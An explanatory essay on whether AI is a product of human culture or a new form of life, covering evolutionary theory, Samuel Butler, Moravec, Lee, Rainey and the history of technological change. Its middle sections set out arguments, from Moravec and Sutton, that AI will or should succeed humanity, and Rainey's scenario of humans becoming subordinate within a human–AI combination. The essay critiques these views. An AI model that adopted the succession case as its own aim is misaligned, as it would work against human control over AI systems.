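# Is artificial intelligence a product of culture or a new kind of life? Machines, evolution and human control

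## What "biological", "cultural" and "evolve" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers both to a field of research and to the computer systems it produces. These systems do work that takes intelligence when people do it, such as holding a conversation, translating, writing programs or planning a series of steps. People have compared machines with evolving organisms since 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler published an article on the subject four years after *On the Origin of Species*. One view is that AI is a product of human culture, like writing, print and the steam engine. Another is that it is closer to a new form of life, with lineages that multiply, compete and change, and that might one day do so without people.

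The disagreement mixes three questions. Is AI a tool, something like an organism, or a mixture? By what process does it change from one generation of systems to the next? And who controls that process? Answering one settles less about the others than it may seem to. A wolf and a sheepdog are the same kind of thing, and both descend from animals whose inherited differences affected how many young they left, but people choose which sheepdogs breed. English is not an organism, yet it has ancestors and dialects, and it changes without anyone controlling it. Passenger aircraft also change from one generation to the next, but a few manufacturers and regulators decide nearly all of the changes.

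### Making a language model

Much of the present dispute concerns language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its core is a neural network, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called model weights, which start out random. Engineers collect an enormous body of text from books, websites and program code and run it through the network, which repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a word. An automatic procedure compares each prediction with the actual fragment and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of fragments, the network can produce fluent text on most subjects. The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on example answers, on ratings by people or other models, and on tasks such as programming exercises where software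 can check the result. After testing the model, the developer releases it, either as a service on the developer's own computers or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. The weights ordinarily stay fixed after release, however many people use the model. To turn the model into an AI agent, programmers run it in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, another program carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command, until it reaches the goal or a limit.

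The word "generation" is ambiguous for AI models. Anyone who has the file of weights can copy it exactly to make another instance of the same model. Fine-tuning produces an altered descendant. A company's next major model may start again from random weights, in which case mostly know-how, code and data carry over from the old one.

### Two adjectives, several senses

"Biological" can mean made of cells or of what cells produce. It can also mean produced by selection of genes, as eyes and wings were. Or it can mean organised like an organism, with parts that work together to take in energy, repair damage and make offspring. A wolf is biological in all three senses, which is why one word is enough in everyday speech.

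Some things are biological in one sense but not in another. A beaver's dam is dead wood and mud, and it isn't organised like an organism, but the beaver's disposition to build it comes from gene selection. In 2010 the geneticist Craig Venter announced a bacterium that was living matter and organised like other bacteria, but his team had built its genome in a laboratory. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith remarked at the time, in correspondence printed in Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, that it had a formal parent, which supplied the pattern, and a material parent, which supplied the matter. A computer virus has no cells or genes, but, like an organism, it makes copies of itself.

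The word "cultural" also has several meanings. An artefact is cultural in one sense if people who learn from one another built it, as is true of almost everything in a workshop. Unlike a steam engine, an encyclopedia is also cultural in a second sense, because its contents are what people have written. In a third sense, something is cultural if it changes through social learning. Steam engines changed this way, as engineers copied, taught and improved on one another's designs. So do the songs of some birds, which no person built.

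People who study cultural evolution usually adopt a definition by Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) quotes. In substance, culture is any information that can alter what an individual does and that the individual acquired from others of its own species, through teaching, imitation or the like. Read strictly, this definition would count a language model as a store of culture, like a book, and not as a learner, because the model acquires information from people but is not a member of their species. It is debatable whether this reflects a deep fact about AI or is an accident of a definition written with humans and other animals in mind. An accident seems more likely, since the clause about species makes no difference when everyone concerned is human.

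A language model is cultural in every sense on this list. People built it, human writing went into its weights, and developers improve it by studying what other developers did. It is not living matter, and gene selection shaped its makers, not the model. Its organisation is only partly like that of a living thing. A model running as an agent takes in information, acts, detects that a step failed and tries another, as animals do, but it does not ordinarily secure its own electricity, repair its own hardware or produce its own successors. The same system can therefore be thoroughly cultural in its origin and contents and partly life-like in its behaviour. Showing that AI consists of human writing and engineering does not show that it could never spread like a weed, and an AI system that copied itself from computer to computer would still have human culture in its weights.

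### What it takes to evolve

In ordinary speech, anything that changes over time "evolves". Buskes (2013), in *Darwinism Extended*, uses the solar system to show how little this sense of the word requires. Of the bodies that once circled the sun, those whose speed and distance did not balance fell into it, hit one another or flew off, and the planets are what remained. This is sorting, even selection of a kind. But planets have no offspring, so one round of sorting cannot build on another, and nothing intricate develops. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2009) similarly argues that changes in the frequency of skills, beliefs and artefacts are not enough to show that culture evolves, because that depends on the mechanism of change.

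*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) distinguishes three kinds of account, from weakest to strongest. An evolutionary account explains the current mix of cultural items by the mix that came before it. A selectional account adds that some types become more common because they do better than others. A replicative account also requires that the items copy themselves much as genes do. Richard Dawkins called such self-copying units of culture "memes". Someone who says that AI evolves may mean any of these, and evidence for the weakest claim does not support the stronger ones.

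For the selectional claim the standard test comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin; Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls his version perhaps the most commonly cited. As Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, put it, evolution by natural selection rests on three principles:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ from one another.
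2. Differential fitness: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: fitness is heritable, so that parents who leave many offspring tend to have offspring who do the same.

While these conditions hold, the population changes. From here on, "natural selection" means change in a population that happens because some inherited variants survive or are copied more than others.

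The list does not mention genes, and Lewontin wrote that cultural inheritance would serve as well as the genetic kind (he later denied, with Joseph Fracchia, that culture has any real counterpart to reproduction). Nor does it require scarcity or struggle. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat are under selection if one divides faster. The list does not even require living things. Lewontin described experiments by Sol Spiegelman's group, who put a copying enzyme and the four building blocks of RNA into a test tube and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced mutant molecules. When the experimenters added a substance that hinders copying, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double and one resistant mutant took 2.0, so the mutant took over the mixture.

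However, a population can meet all three conditions without changing. Godfrey-Smith gives an example, adapted from Robert Brandon, in his textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*. In it, a population has two large and two small individuals. The large ones leave three offspring between them, two large and one small, while the small ones leave one small offspring. Large individuals reproduce more, and offspring tend to resemble their parents, but the next generation again contains two of each because imperfect inheritance has cancelled the large individuals' advantage.

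Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) also challenge the requirement of heredity in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*. They simulated two types of unit that never reproduce. The surroundings produce the units by a random process, and each unit alters the surroundings in a way that makes more of its own type likely. At intervals the program wipes out every unit, so that only the altered surroundings carry over. The type that was better at altering its surroundings could still come to predominate. The simulation contains no new mutations, so it demonstrates only a shift in proportions and not the evolution of a complex organ such as an eye. The result is still relevant to machines, because people and factories produce them and other machines of the same type seldom do.

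How fast can selection work? The simplest model, which Godfrey-Smith sets out in the same chapter, needs only a line of algebra. Let a variant make up a fraction p of a population, let each of its members leave a copies on average, and let each member of the rival type leave b. If all copies are exact and the parents then disappear, the variant's share in the next generation is

p′ = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

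Dividing this by the rival's new share gives a simpler rule:

p′ / (1 − p′) = (a/b) × p / (1 − p).

p / (1 − p) is the variant's odds, the number of individuals that have it divided by the number that don't. Each generation multiplies these odds by the same factor.

A variant that forms 1% of the population and has a 10% copying advantage starts with odds of 1 to 99, which grow by a factor of 1.1 each generation. After 25 generations it is still just under a tenth of the population. It passes one half at the 49th generation, and another 48 generations take it beyond 99%. The climb from 1% to a majority therefore takes 49 years with one generation a year, or seven weeks with one generation a day.

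How long the change takes depends on the size of the advantage and the length of a generation. An advantage of 1% would need 462 generations to produce the same change. Lewontin cites pollen of the evening primrose in which one gene variant beats its rival by 2.7 to 1. If nothing opposed that advantage, the losing variant would fall to a tenth of its frequency in 2.3 generations. The model also assumes that the advantage stays constant and that no newcomers arrive. Neither assumption is safe for a commercial product, because a competitor who sees a rival gaining can copy the feature responsible.

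### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet, and we can't tell from them which traits will spread or whether anything complex will result. In a 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith responded by asking how Darwinian a process is, rather than whether it is Darwinian at all. He treats the properties that matter as dimensions of a space. Textbook cases, such as a population of animals adapting to a colder climate, sit in one corner, and marginal cases lie further away. Abrantes, in *Culture and Transitions in Individuality*, counts eight dimensions in the book. Some concern how a body with many parts reproduces, for instance whether it starts again from a single cell, and these apply only loosely to software. Others apply directly. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich apply the scheme to AI and add considerations from the study of culture.

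Copying fidelity is the most basic dimension. Copies must be accurate enough for improvements to accumulate faster than they are lost, but if they are perfect, no new variants appear and selection soon has nothing to choose between. The machinery that copies DNA makes about one error in 100,000 letters, and proofreading and repair reduce the final rate by a factor of at least a hundred. Digital copying can be exact for practical purposes. Boudry and Friederich point out that most computer viruses are marginal cases for this reason, because they multiply but do not vary. Any variation among AI models has to come from sources other than copying errors, chiefly training and deliberate changes by developers.

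Evolution and design also differ in the size of their steps. Textbook evolution proceeds by small modifications, each of which must bring an immediate benefit, and it works best where a small change in design makes a small change in success. Where small changes can make a large difference, a population gets stuck on a mediocre design because every nearby alternative is worse. Engineers can discard such a design and draw up a very different one because they understand, if imperfectly, what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich expect AI to change largely through such big steps, whether designed by people or by self-improving AI systems.

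A population is also closer to a textbook case of natural selection when success depends on the traits of its individuals. If success depends instead on their location or on luck, the result is drift, which is change without adaptation. An AI model that spreads because its maker also sells the most popular phone is, to that extent, a poor example of selection for the model's own qualities.

Traits can be passed on by several routes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Cultural Evolution* distinguishes vertical transmission, from parent to offspring, from oblique transmission, in which the young learn from other members of the older generation. Horizontal transmission is between contemporaries, and the term also covers transfer between separate lines of descent. Human genes are passed on vertically, while culture uses all three routes and changes faster because of horizontal transmission.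 A fine-tuned model that keeps most of its parent's weights inherits them vertically, whereas a laboratory that adopts a rival's training method acquires it horizontally. Boudry and Friederich argue that as such borrowing mixes the lines of descent, natural selection "loses traction". That seems right for whole lineages, since a firm's models can no longer gain or lose an advantage from traits that all models share, but it is less clear for the traits themselves. Bacteria pass genes for antibiotic resistance across species, yet the spread of resistance is among the best-known examples of natural selection.

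The last dimension is foresight, which can enter into variation, selection or both. Variation is blind when new variants arise without regard to what would be useful, and guided when someone produces them with an idea of what will work. Selection can likewise be left to circumstances or made by someone with a purpose, whether or not the variation was guided. Among wolves, both are blind. Traditional dog breeders rely on chance mutations but choose which puppies to breed, and this control over reproduction makes the process domestication. A gene-edited plant that escapes into a meadow began as a guided variant and faces blind selection. In aircraft design, variation and selection are both largely guided.

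Lewontin's conditions hold in all these cases. Buskes concludes that cultural change can be guided and still be Darwinian, because the defining feature is cumulative selection, in which each round works on the results of the last. Boudry and Friederich hold that guidance makes a process less like textbook Darwinian evolution, and that guiding selection matters more than guiding variation, since whoever selects determines what the process favours. These positions are compatible, because Buskes addresses what counts as Darwinian while Boudry and Friederich address what one may predict. Their point is more useful for predictions about AI. AI systems vary, get copied at different rates and pass on their features, but nobody can infer from this what later systems will be like without knowing who or what does the selecting.

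A population can also move within this space. Godfrey-Smith's example is the cells of an animal's body, whose remote ancestors lived singly and competed as bacteria do now. These cells still divide, vary and die, but the organism suppresses competition between them, and their fate depends mostly on their position in the body. He calls this change "de-Darwinizing". It can reverse, as in cancer, where cells compete again and harm the body.

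## Machines as living things, human limbs or human descendants

Samuel Butler read Darwin while running a sheep station in New Zealand, and within a few years he had published two opposite accounts of machines, one describing them as a new form of life and the other as detachable parts of the human body. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec added a rival to both when he described intelligent machines as humanity's children. The choice between these accounts matters for human control because living things and children might have plans of their own, while limbs would not.

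### A mechanical kingdom

Butler first set out his account in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" that the Christchurch newspaper the *Press* printed on 13 June 1863. He proposed that machines formed a kingdom beside the plants and animals, with the lever as its earliest ancestor and the giant steamship *Great Eastern* among its latest members. Watches, he wrote, had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day make clocks extinct. He also argued that some machines had useless organs left over from earlier designs. His example in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel that reworked these ideas, was the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which had once kept the hot bowl off the table.

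Butler also wrote that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. This makes machines domesticated, but Butler expected the roles to reverse. As machines became stronger and better at regulating themselves, people would become to them what horses and dogs are to people. He reasoned that the machines would treat us kindly because they would need us to feed them, mend them and deliver their young. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, that would prove they were already slaves.

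It proves less than that, since people cannot do without wheat either. But humans can choose the machines and still lose control. A mill owner can choose every engine he buys but still be unable to give up engines while his competitors keep theirs. Current arguments about a gradual loss of human influence have the same structure.

It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant any of this. In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, he regretted that reviewers had read the chapters on machines as an attempt to make Darwin's theory look absurd. In the novel, a traveller reaches a country that has destroyed all machinery invented in the previous 271 years, after a professor persuaded its people that machines would supplant them. The professor's treatise, "The Book of the Machines", argues that machines could develop more consciousness even though they have little now, since a mollusc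 does not have much either. It then takes up the objection that machines do not reproduce.

The professor replies that nearly all machines are made by other machines. If someone objects that people make them do it, he points to red clover. The plant cannot set seed unless a bumblebee carries its pollen, but nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, he argues, as people are part of the machines'. Another objection is that a machine for making thimbles does not make thimble-making machines. He replies that a butterfly does not directly produce another butterfly either, since its egg first becomes a caterpillar, and that most ants and bees never breed. Finally, he says it is a mistake to look for a single parent of a steam engine, because the engine is more like a city, and each of its parts has its own breeders.

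The professor is right about dependence. If needing another species to reproduce disqualified something from being alive, a good part of nature would not count as living. The settlers in Butler's part of New Zealand sowed red clover, which set little seed until they brought over English bumblebees in 1885, but the clover was alive all along. Some living things depend on others far more heavily. Seedless bananas need people to plant their shoots. Many insects carry bacteria that live only inside them and pass from mother to young. The mitochondria that supply our cells with energy descend from free-living bacteria but have kept only remnants of their ancestors' DNA, as the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023) notes in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*.

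Steam engines fail on a different test. Suppose that someone destroyed every red clover plant and seed in the world. The species would be gone, because the pattern for making clover exists only in clover. If someone destroyed every steam engine of a certain type, a workshop could build it again from drawings and from what its engineers remember. The bee carries pollen without contributing anything to the design of clover, whereas people and their drawings supply the whole design of an engine. What descends from one engine to the next is therefore mostly knowledge, and it passes through people. (John von Neumann later worked out how a machine could carry a description of itself and pass it on.)

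A language model is closer to clover in this respect. If every copy of a model's weights disappeared, its makers could train something similar, but in practice they could not recover the same model. Butler's reply to the objection about reproduction therefore fits software better than the machinery he knew. It removes one reason for denying that machines are alive, but it does not show that they are.

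### Limbs outside the body

Two years after his first letter, Butler contradicted it in the same newspaper. In *Lucubratio Ebria* (roughly "a drunken night's study"), which the *Press* printed on 29 July 1865, he wrote that it is a mistake to follow "a previous correspondent of this paper", meaning himself, and treat machines as animals that will triumph over us. He presented the piece as a vision brought on by hot whisky, but admitted in a letter that he had written it on tea and had weighed nearly every sentence.

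On this view, machines are limbs. Other animals keep all their limbs attached to their bodies and can change them only over many generations. Humans learned to add new ones on purpose, beginning with a stick, and became what Butler called "machinate mammals". An umbrella is an organ for wet weather, a pocket-book holds part of the memory, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once.

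Butler also explained how such limbs pass to the next generation. He described people as children of the plough, the ship and the printing press as well as of their parents, because the institutions and technology of their birthplace determine which limbs they will have. He wrote that natural selection preserved useful new limbs, which "descended with modifications". This came close to the later idea of cultural evolution. He supported it partly with claims about the fixity of Chinese civilisation and the near-inhumanity of "savage" tribes. These claims were ordinary Victorian prejudice, and his argument does not depend on them.

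The danger Butler saw in this account was unequal wealth, not a revolt of the machines. If limbs can be bought, the rich have more of them, and he declared that the main varieties of the human race were now the rich and the poor. In *Erewhon*, he gave the same theory to a writer who argues against the machine-breakers and loses. This writer observes that a spade lengthens a man's forearm. He wants to keep the machines, though he worries that they make life so easy that weak people will survive and have children.

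Scientists and philosophers took up the idea in the twentieth century. Alfred Lotka, a founder of mathematical biology, wrote in 1945 of "exosomatic" evolution, meaning evolution outside the body, in which people acquire instruments instead of growing organs. In his 1959 lectures *The Future of Man*, the biologist Peter Medawar described a second system of human inheritance, in which information passes from one generation to the next through teaching and records instead of genes. The philosopher Karl Popper said in his 1965 lecture *Of Clouds and Clocks* that humans grow spectacles and microscopes instead of better eyes, and paper, printing presses and libraries instead of better memories.

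This explains well why so many machines suit human purposes, since a tool that helps no one seldom gets copied. It is less clear whose purposes they serve. A person's arm serves that person, but the program that chooses what someone sees on a social network serves the company and its advertisers as well as the user. When their interests diverge, the program may be closer to manipulating the user than to extending the user's abilities.

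A part of a body can also stop serving it. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey describes cancers that pass from one animal to another, including a venereal tumour of dogs, a facial tumour of Tasmanian devils and several cancers of shellfish. Each began as ordinary cells in one animal, escaped the body's controls and became a separate lineage that has continued to mutate and undergo selection over many generations. If cells can do this, a machine that began as a human limb may not remain one.

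### Mind children

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years and that humanity would eventually be displaced by its own artificial offspring. He modelled this on the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory that the first living things were clay crystals that copied their own defects. In that theory, the crystals came to use carbon molecules as aids, until the molecules became the better copiers and replaced the clay. Moravec thought that a second takeover was under way, in which culture, carried until then by brains that genes had built, was producing machines that would carry it on without brains or genes.

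His case that we should welcome this can be set out as five premises:

1. Humans inherit culture as well as genes, and culture accounts for most of the difference between modern people and their Stone Age ancestors.
2. Machines already do part of the work of maintaining and extending this culture, and in time they will do all of it, including building and improving their successors.
3. Machines improve much faster than bodies evolve, so humans will not be able to compete with them.
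4. Whatever carries on our culture is our offspring, even if it has none of our genes.
5. Parents should accept, and even take pride in, being succeeded by their offspring.

The premises that machines will do all the work and outcompete people are forecasts, and they may prove wrong. Even if they are correct, they don't establish what we should welcome unless we also accept the claims about offspring and parents. Moravec softened the prospect by suggesting that the machines would remember us, and that people might transfer their minds into computers while a robot surgeon replaced the brain layer by layer. But if the transfer worked, those people would have survived and would not need the consolation of having children.

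Inheriting a culture is not enough to make something a descendant, because culture passes between strangers and enemies as readily as from parent to child. After Rome conquered Greece, destroying the city of Corinth in 146 BC, educated Romans learned Greek, copied Greek statues and studied Greek philosophy, but this did not make them the children of the Greeks. The best case for counting cultural heirs as descendants is the adopted child, who may share no recent ancestry with the parents and still be their child in every way that matters to the family. But the parents also bring the child up, with affection and obligations on both sides, and the Romans had no such relationship with the Greeks. The computer scientist Bill Joy made a related objection in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), an essay in *Wired* magazine. He thought that robots would probably exist in a way so unlike ours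 that they would in no sense be our children.

The claim about parents has a different weakness, which is that descent does very little to justify replacing us. Parents can accept being succeeded because they would have died anyway and their children did not cause their deaths. A son who evicts his mother so that he can use her house wrongs her, even though he is her descendant. If the machines' lives would be good enough to justify replacing us, they would be just as good even if the machines had come from another planet. Descent might matter more if people chose to have fewer children over some centuries and left the world to machines they had raised, but then it would be people's consent that made the change acceptable.

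Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of machines by reward), has defended succession more recently. In *AI Succession*, a 2023 talk, he urged people to prepare for it instead of resisting it. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no body speaks for humanity as a whole or decides how the world should be run, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He concluded that succession to AI, or to people enhanced by it, is inevitable, but that we can choose whether to regard the successors as our offspring and be proud of them or as strangers and be horrified.

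The last step is the weakest. Intelligence helps in gaining power, but so do armies, property, large numbers of people and the law, and very clever people often work for less clever ones. The first step shows only that coordination is difficult, not that it is impossible, since governments that agree on little else have restricted nuclear tests and banned the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Even if succession were inevitable, that would be no reason to think it good. Patel replied that succession could lead to many different futures, so people still have a reason to care which one comes about.

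In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described one bad outcome, a technologically brilliant civilisation in which nobody is conscious and so nobody benefits. This possibility is a problem for both Sutton's and Moravec's pride in machine successors. If the successors feel nothing, the comparison with children fails on what usually matters most to parents, their children's happiness. Whether a machine could be conscious is a separate dispute, and inheriting a culture would not settle it. Rekveld objects in *darwin among the machines* that the idea of a successor assumes humans rule the planet now, which is doubtful.

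### Software species

Whether machines are pictured as limbs, as Butler does, or as children, as Moravec does, influence runs mainly one way, from people to machines. Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks it runs both ways. *Is Software the Result of Top-Down Intelligent Design or Evolution?*, his article in Communications of the ACM, starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's claim that software is the opposite of an evolved thing. Dennett's example was an elevator controller, for which an engineer works out every contingency in advance. Lee accepts this for elevators, but not for Wikipedia or a banking system. Programmers assemble such systems from parts that others wrote, in programming languages that have outlived their competitors, and many attempts fail along the way.

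Lee calls the evolving populations technospecies. An individual is a running program or set of programs, and a technospecies is a collection of programs that can "interbreed", meaning that programmers combine their modules to make new programs. He points out that Wikipedia reacts to its surroundings, runs for a while unaided, needs electricity as nourishment, repairs itself by detecting vandalism, and replicates with human help.

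Some of these similarities are weak. Vandalism detection protects the articles, but it cannot replace a burnt-out disk. Interbreeding distinguishes one animal species from another because most species cannot mix. Programmers with enough patience can combine almost any two pieces of software, so it is unclear where one technospecies ends and the next begins.

Lee's account of selection is stronger. In a longer version on the website of his book *Plato and the Nerd*, he describes how Microsoft, from about 1995, built its browser into Windows free of charge to kill off competing browsers. He compares this with predation, which steers the evolution of prey by killing some of them. He concludes that evolution with a facilitator is still evolution, and by Lewontin's conditions he is right. But this selection was guided, because Microsoft had decided which browser it wanted to survive, whereas predators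 don't plan the future of their prey.

Lee describes the relation between people and software as a symbiosis, a close association of different species, because each would be in serious trouble without the other. This is plausible, and he thinks it should calm some, though not all, of the fear of AI. But symbiosis comes in degrees. Clover and bumblebees need each other yet remain separate organisms with separate offspring, while the bacterium that became the mitochondrion stopped being a separate organism.

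### Could humans and AI become one individual?

Rainey and Hochberg argue in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that as humans and AI come to rely on each other more, the two could form a single individual on which natural selection acts as a whole. Biologists call such a change an evolutionary transition in individuality. It has happened several times: genes joined into chromosomes, one kind of microbe became the mitochondrion inside another to form the complex cell, and single cells gave rise to animals and plants.

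Combinations of person and AI would count as such individuals only if they satisfied Lewontin's conditions as combinations. A person's inability to work without AI is not enough. Heredity is the hard condition to meet when the partners are unrelated, because a child gets genes from its parents, but something must also ensure that it gets their AI.

Rainey argued in 2023 that rules imposed from outside, which he calls scaffolding, could ensure it. He illustrated this with an experiment on two strains of bacteria, identical except that one glowed red and the other green. Sixty small wells each received an equal mixture, which looks yellow. Every 48 hours the experimenters chose thirty of the sixty communities, took two samples of about a hundred cells from each, and used them to start sixty new ones. When they chose at random, the green strain, which grew slightly faster, took over every community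 within 35 rounds. When they chose the communities closest to yellow, the mixture persisted. The procedure made the pairs of strains into units of selection, even though the bacteria could not reproduce as pairs.

The experiment shows that an outside rule can hold partners together against the interest of the faster-growing one, but not that they would stay together once the rule was gone. Rainey relies on theoretical models for that. In these models, the partners evolve ways of regulating each other, and the community still resembles its parent after the scaffold is removed.

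Rainey imagines a law requiring everyone to have an AI device and parents to copy its contents to a device for each child. The algorithms on it would have adapted to the parents, so families would differ in their AI as well as their genes. Inheritance from one parent, as with mitochondria, would probably work best because it would avoid conflict between two inherited versions. He thinks this is much more likely than a transition in which human societies become something like beehives, since societies do not leave offspring societies that resemble them. The journal introduction *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a proposal from the same issue for a past human transition, in which a closed band of people together with its culture emerged as a single higher-level organism more than half a million years ago.

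Rainey himself raises the objection that parents could equally well be obliged to hand down hammers. He replies that AI learns from its user and responds at once, so dependence can deepen quickly. That difference is real, but it concerns how much the two partners affect each other. A hammer would satisfy the rule of inheritance just as well, and in one respect better, because nobody updates it. When a company replaces the model behind all its customers' assistants, it overwrites much of what distinguishes one family's AI from another's. Only the stored memories and settings would pass down through the family, and these would have to affect how many children people have.

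Time is a further difficulty for the transition, which Rainey describes as "imminently realizable". Governments could impose the rule within a few years, but selection on the combinations could go no faster than human reproduction. In the earlier example, the climb from 1% to a majority took 49 generations even with a 10% advantage, or roughly 1,200 to 1,500 years at 25 to 30 years per generation. People and their AI can adapt to each other much faster through learning and redesign, but these don't require a new evolutionary individual.

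Rainey's 2026 article treats this proposal as one of several possibilities. He coins the term "autogenic" for transitions in which the new partner arises from within the lineage, as AI arose from human activity, rather than joining it from outside. AI systems might persist as infrastructure and change the conditions in which humans evolve, without reproducing. He thinks present language models broadly fit this description. AI lineages might instead reproduce independently and then form partnerships with humans, with the conflicts of interest that symbioses bring. Or parents might hand AI down to their children, which he considers the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. The first two cases are less distinct than he suggests, since developers already copy models and fine-tune them into descendants, although people decide when to do it.

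His most plausible example involves companies. Firms vary and compete, but they do not ordinarily reproduce. If a firm's routines, training methods and accumulated knowledge were stored in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system to a new place, recruit staff to work with it, and create a firm that resembled the old one. Franchises already do something like this with manuals. Competition would then favour the combinations of system and staff that produced the most successful copies, and Rainey expects firms would hire and keep people according to how well they complied with the system. This process does not depend on the length of a human generation, so the objection about time is much weaker here.

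He also warns that the partner that starts a transition may not end up in charge of it. When the complex cell arose, one microbe gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the genes and regulates the rest of the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion. Humans could likewise become an essential but subordinate part of a human–AI combination, even though they created the other part. The combination would not necessarily have a mind of its own. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, treats what would make it a cognitive individual as a separate question from its status in evolution.

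The comparison with the cell leaves out human control. In Rainey's examples, a legislature or a company decides what gets copied and to whom, at least at the start, but no one wrote the rules under which the two microbes merged. Rainey worried in 2023 that states or religious groups would use such control to spread algorithms that served their own ends. Rainey's own institute, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, also says in *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, its summary of the 2025 paper, that the outcome depends on how societies govern the integration of AI.

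## How technology changes through human culture

Machines can evolve without being alive if people copy designs, alter them and prefer some to others. This process, technological evolution, is part of cultural evolution. It involves variation, inheritance and selection, as Lewontin's conditions require, but each works differently than in animals and plants.

### Variation, inheritance and selection

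Most variation in technology is guided, unlike mutation in nature. In 1901 the Wright brothers tested about 200 small wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel. They knew from their gliders that they needed more lift, and from earlier experimenters that curved wings lift better than flat ones, which narrowed the range of shapes worth trying. But they could not calculate the best curve, so they used the tunnel to compare the remaining shapes.

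Technology differs more from living things in how it inherits changes. A blacksmith's children are not born with their parent's strong arms. In the early nineteenth century Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought that offspring did inherit such gains, which biologists call the inheritance of acquired characters. It is rare at best in animals but routine in technology. While repairing a model steam engine in the 1760s, James Watt noticed how much steam it wasted by heating and cooling the same cylinder at every stroke. He added a separate vessel for cooling the steam, and later engines had one from the start. The psychologist Liane Gabora gives a simpler example in *An Evolutionary Framework for Cultural Change* (2013). Once somebody had thought of putting a handle on a cup, any later cup could have one.

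Lines of descent in technology also merge, as when an aircraft builder takes an engine from a car maker. In *Historical Reconstruction of Culture Growths and Organic Evolution*, the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber (1931) compared cultures to faunas and floras rather than to organisms, because a culture is a more or less fused collection of elements of different ages and origins. In the 1948 edition of his textbook *Anthropology*, he drew a tree of life, whose branches stay apart once they separate, next to a tree of culture, whose branches keep growing back together. This contrast is too sharp for bacteria, which exchange genes between distant species, and for the many plants that arose as hybrids, but it holds for most animals. A bat, for example, cannot acquire feathers from a bird.

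The palaeontologist Niles Eldredge collected cornets and studied this merging in their history. The cornet is a brass instrument like a short trumpet. French makers began fitting it with valves in the 1820s so that it could play nearly every note of the scale. Around 1855 the Parisian maker Antoine Courtois moved the bell, the flared end of the tube, from the right of the valves to the left, which gave the player's left hand a better grip. The change caught on slowly in France but almost at once in Britain. Makers then applied it to the cheap cornets they still sold with an older kind of valve. The equivalent in animals would be a new trait of modern horses appearing in a surviving herd of their ancestors.

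Eldredge first drew a family tree of 36 cornets, based on 17 features. Because the same innovations appeared on many branches at about the same time, the result looked more like a bush than a tree. In 2007 he and the biologist Ilya Tëmkin published a network of 39 cornets instead. The blog post *Cornets* (2013) describes how they computed family trees in two ways, used another program to find cross-links between the branches, and kept a cross-link only if at least one feature in the simplest trees supported it. According to the post, others probably could not repeat this procedure. The exact pattern of links is therefore less reliable than the general finding that makers borrowed from one another, which dated instruments also show.

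Technology can change through both blind and deliberate selection. In 1908 the French philosopher Alain described the fishing boats of the island of Groix, where builders copied each boat from an earlier one. Badly made boats soon sank, so nobody copied them, and Alain concluded that the sea shaped the boats. Cornet players and makers chose between designs deliberately, often for reasons other than sound. The "shepherd's crook" model, which has a deep curl in its tube, dominated the second half of the nineteenth century. It almost disappeared around 1900, apparently because buyers wanted something that looked modern, but has since come back into favour. An extinct species normally cannot return, but the cornet design could because old instruments, catalogues and patent drawings had preserved it.

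### New technologies as combinations of old ones

Some designs are new solutions rather than modified versions of old ones. In the late 1830s François Périnet invented a cornet valve in which air passes across the piston instead of up or down inside it. Eldredge regards this as a separate solution to the same problem, not a descendant of the earlier valve.

In *Where Darwin doesn't fit*, a 2009 article in *New Scientist*, the economist Brian Arthur argues that the most important inventions, those that are radically new, are combinations of existing technologies. He accepts that helicopters and mobile phones improve through variation and selection, but argues that no series of small changes turned the piston engine into the jet engine, or the electromechanical calculator into the computer. Satellite navigation, for example, combines satellites, atomic clocks, radio equipment and computer chips.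 Inventors also use newly discovered phenomena, as radar uses the reflection of radio waves by metal, but they need existing devices to do so. Each new technology can then become part of others. Arthur calls this combinatorial evolution, and he concludes that Darwin's mechanism applies only once a technology exists.

This conclusion overstates the difference. Lewontin's conditions do not specify where variants come from, and people still keep some combinations and abandon others. Arthur's examples do help explain how designers can take such large steps. Engineers could build a jet engine because they had already developed compressors and turbines for other purposes.

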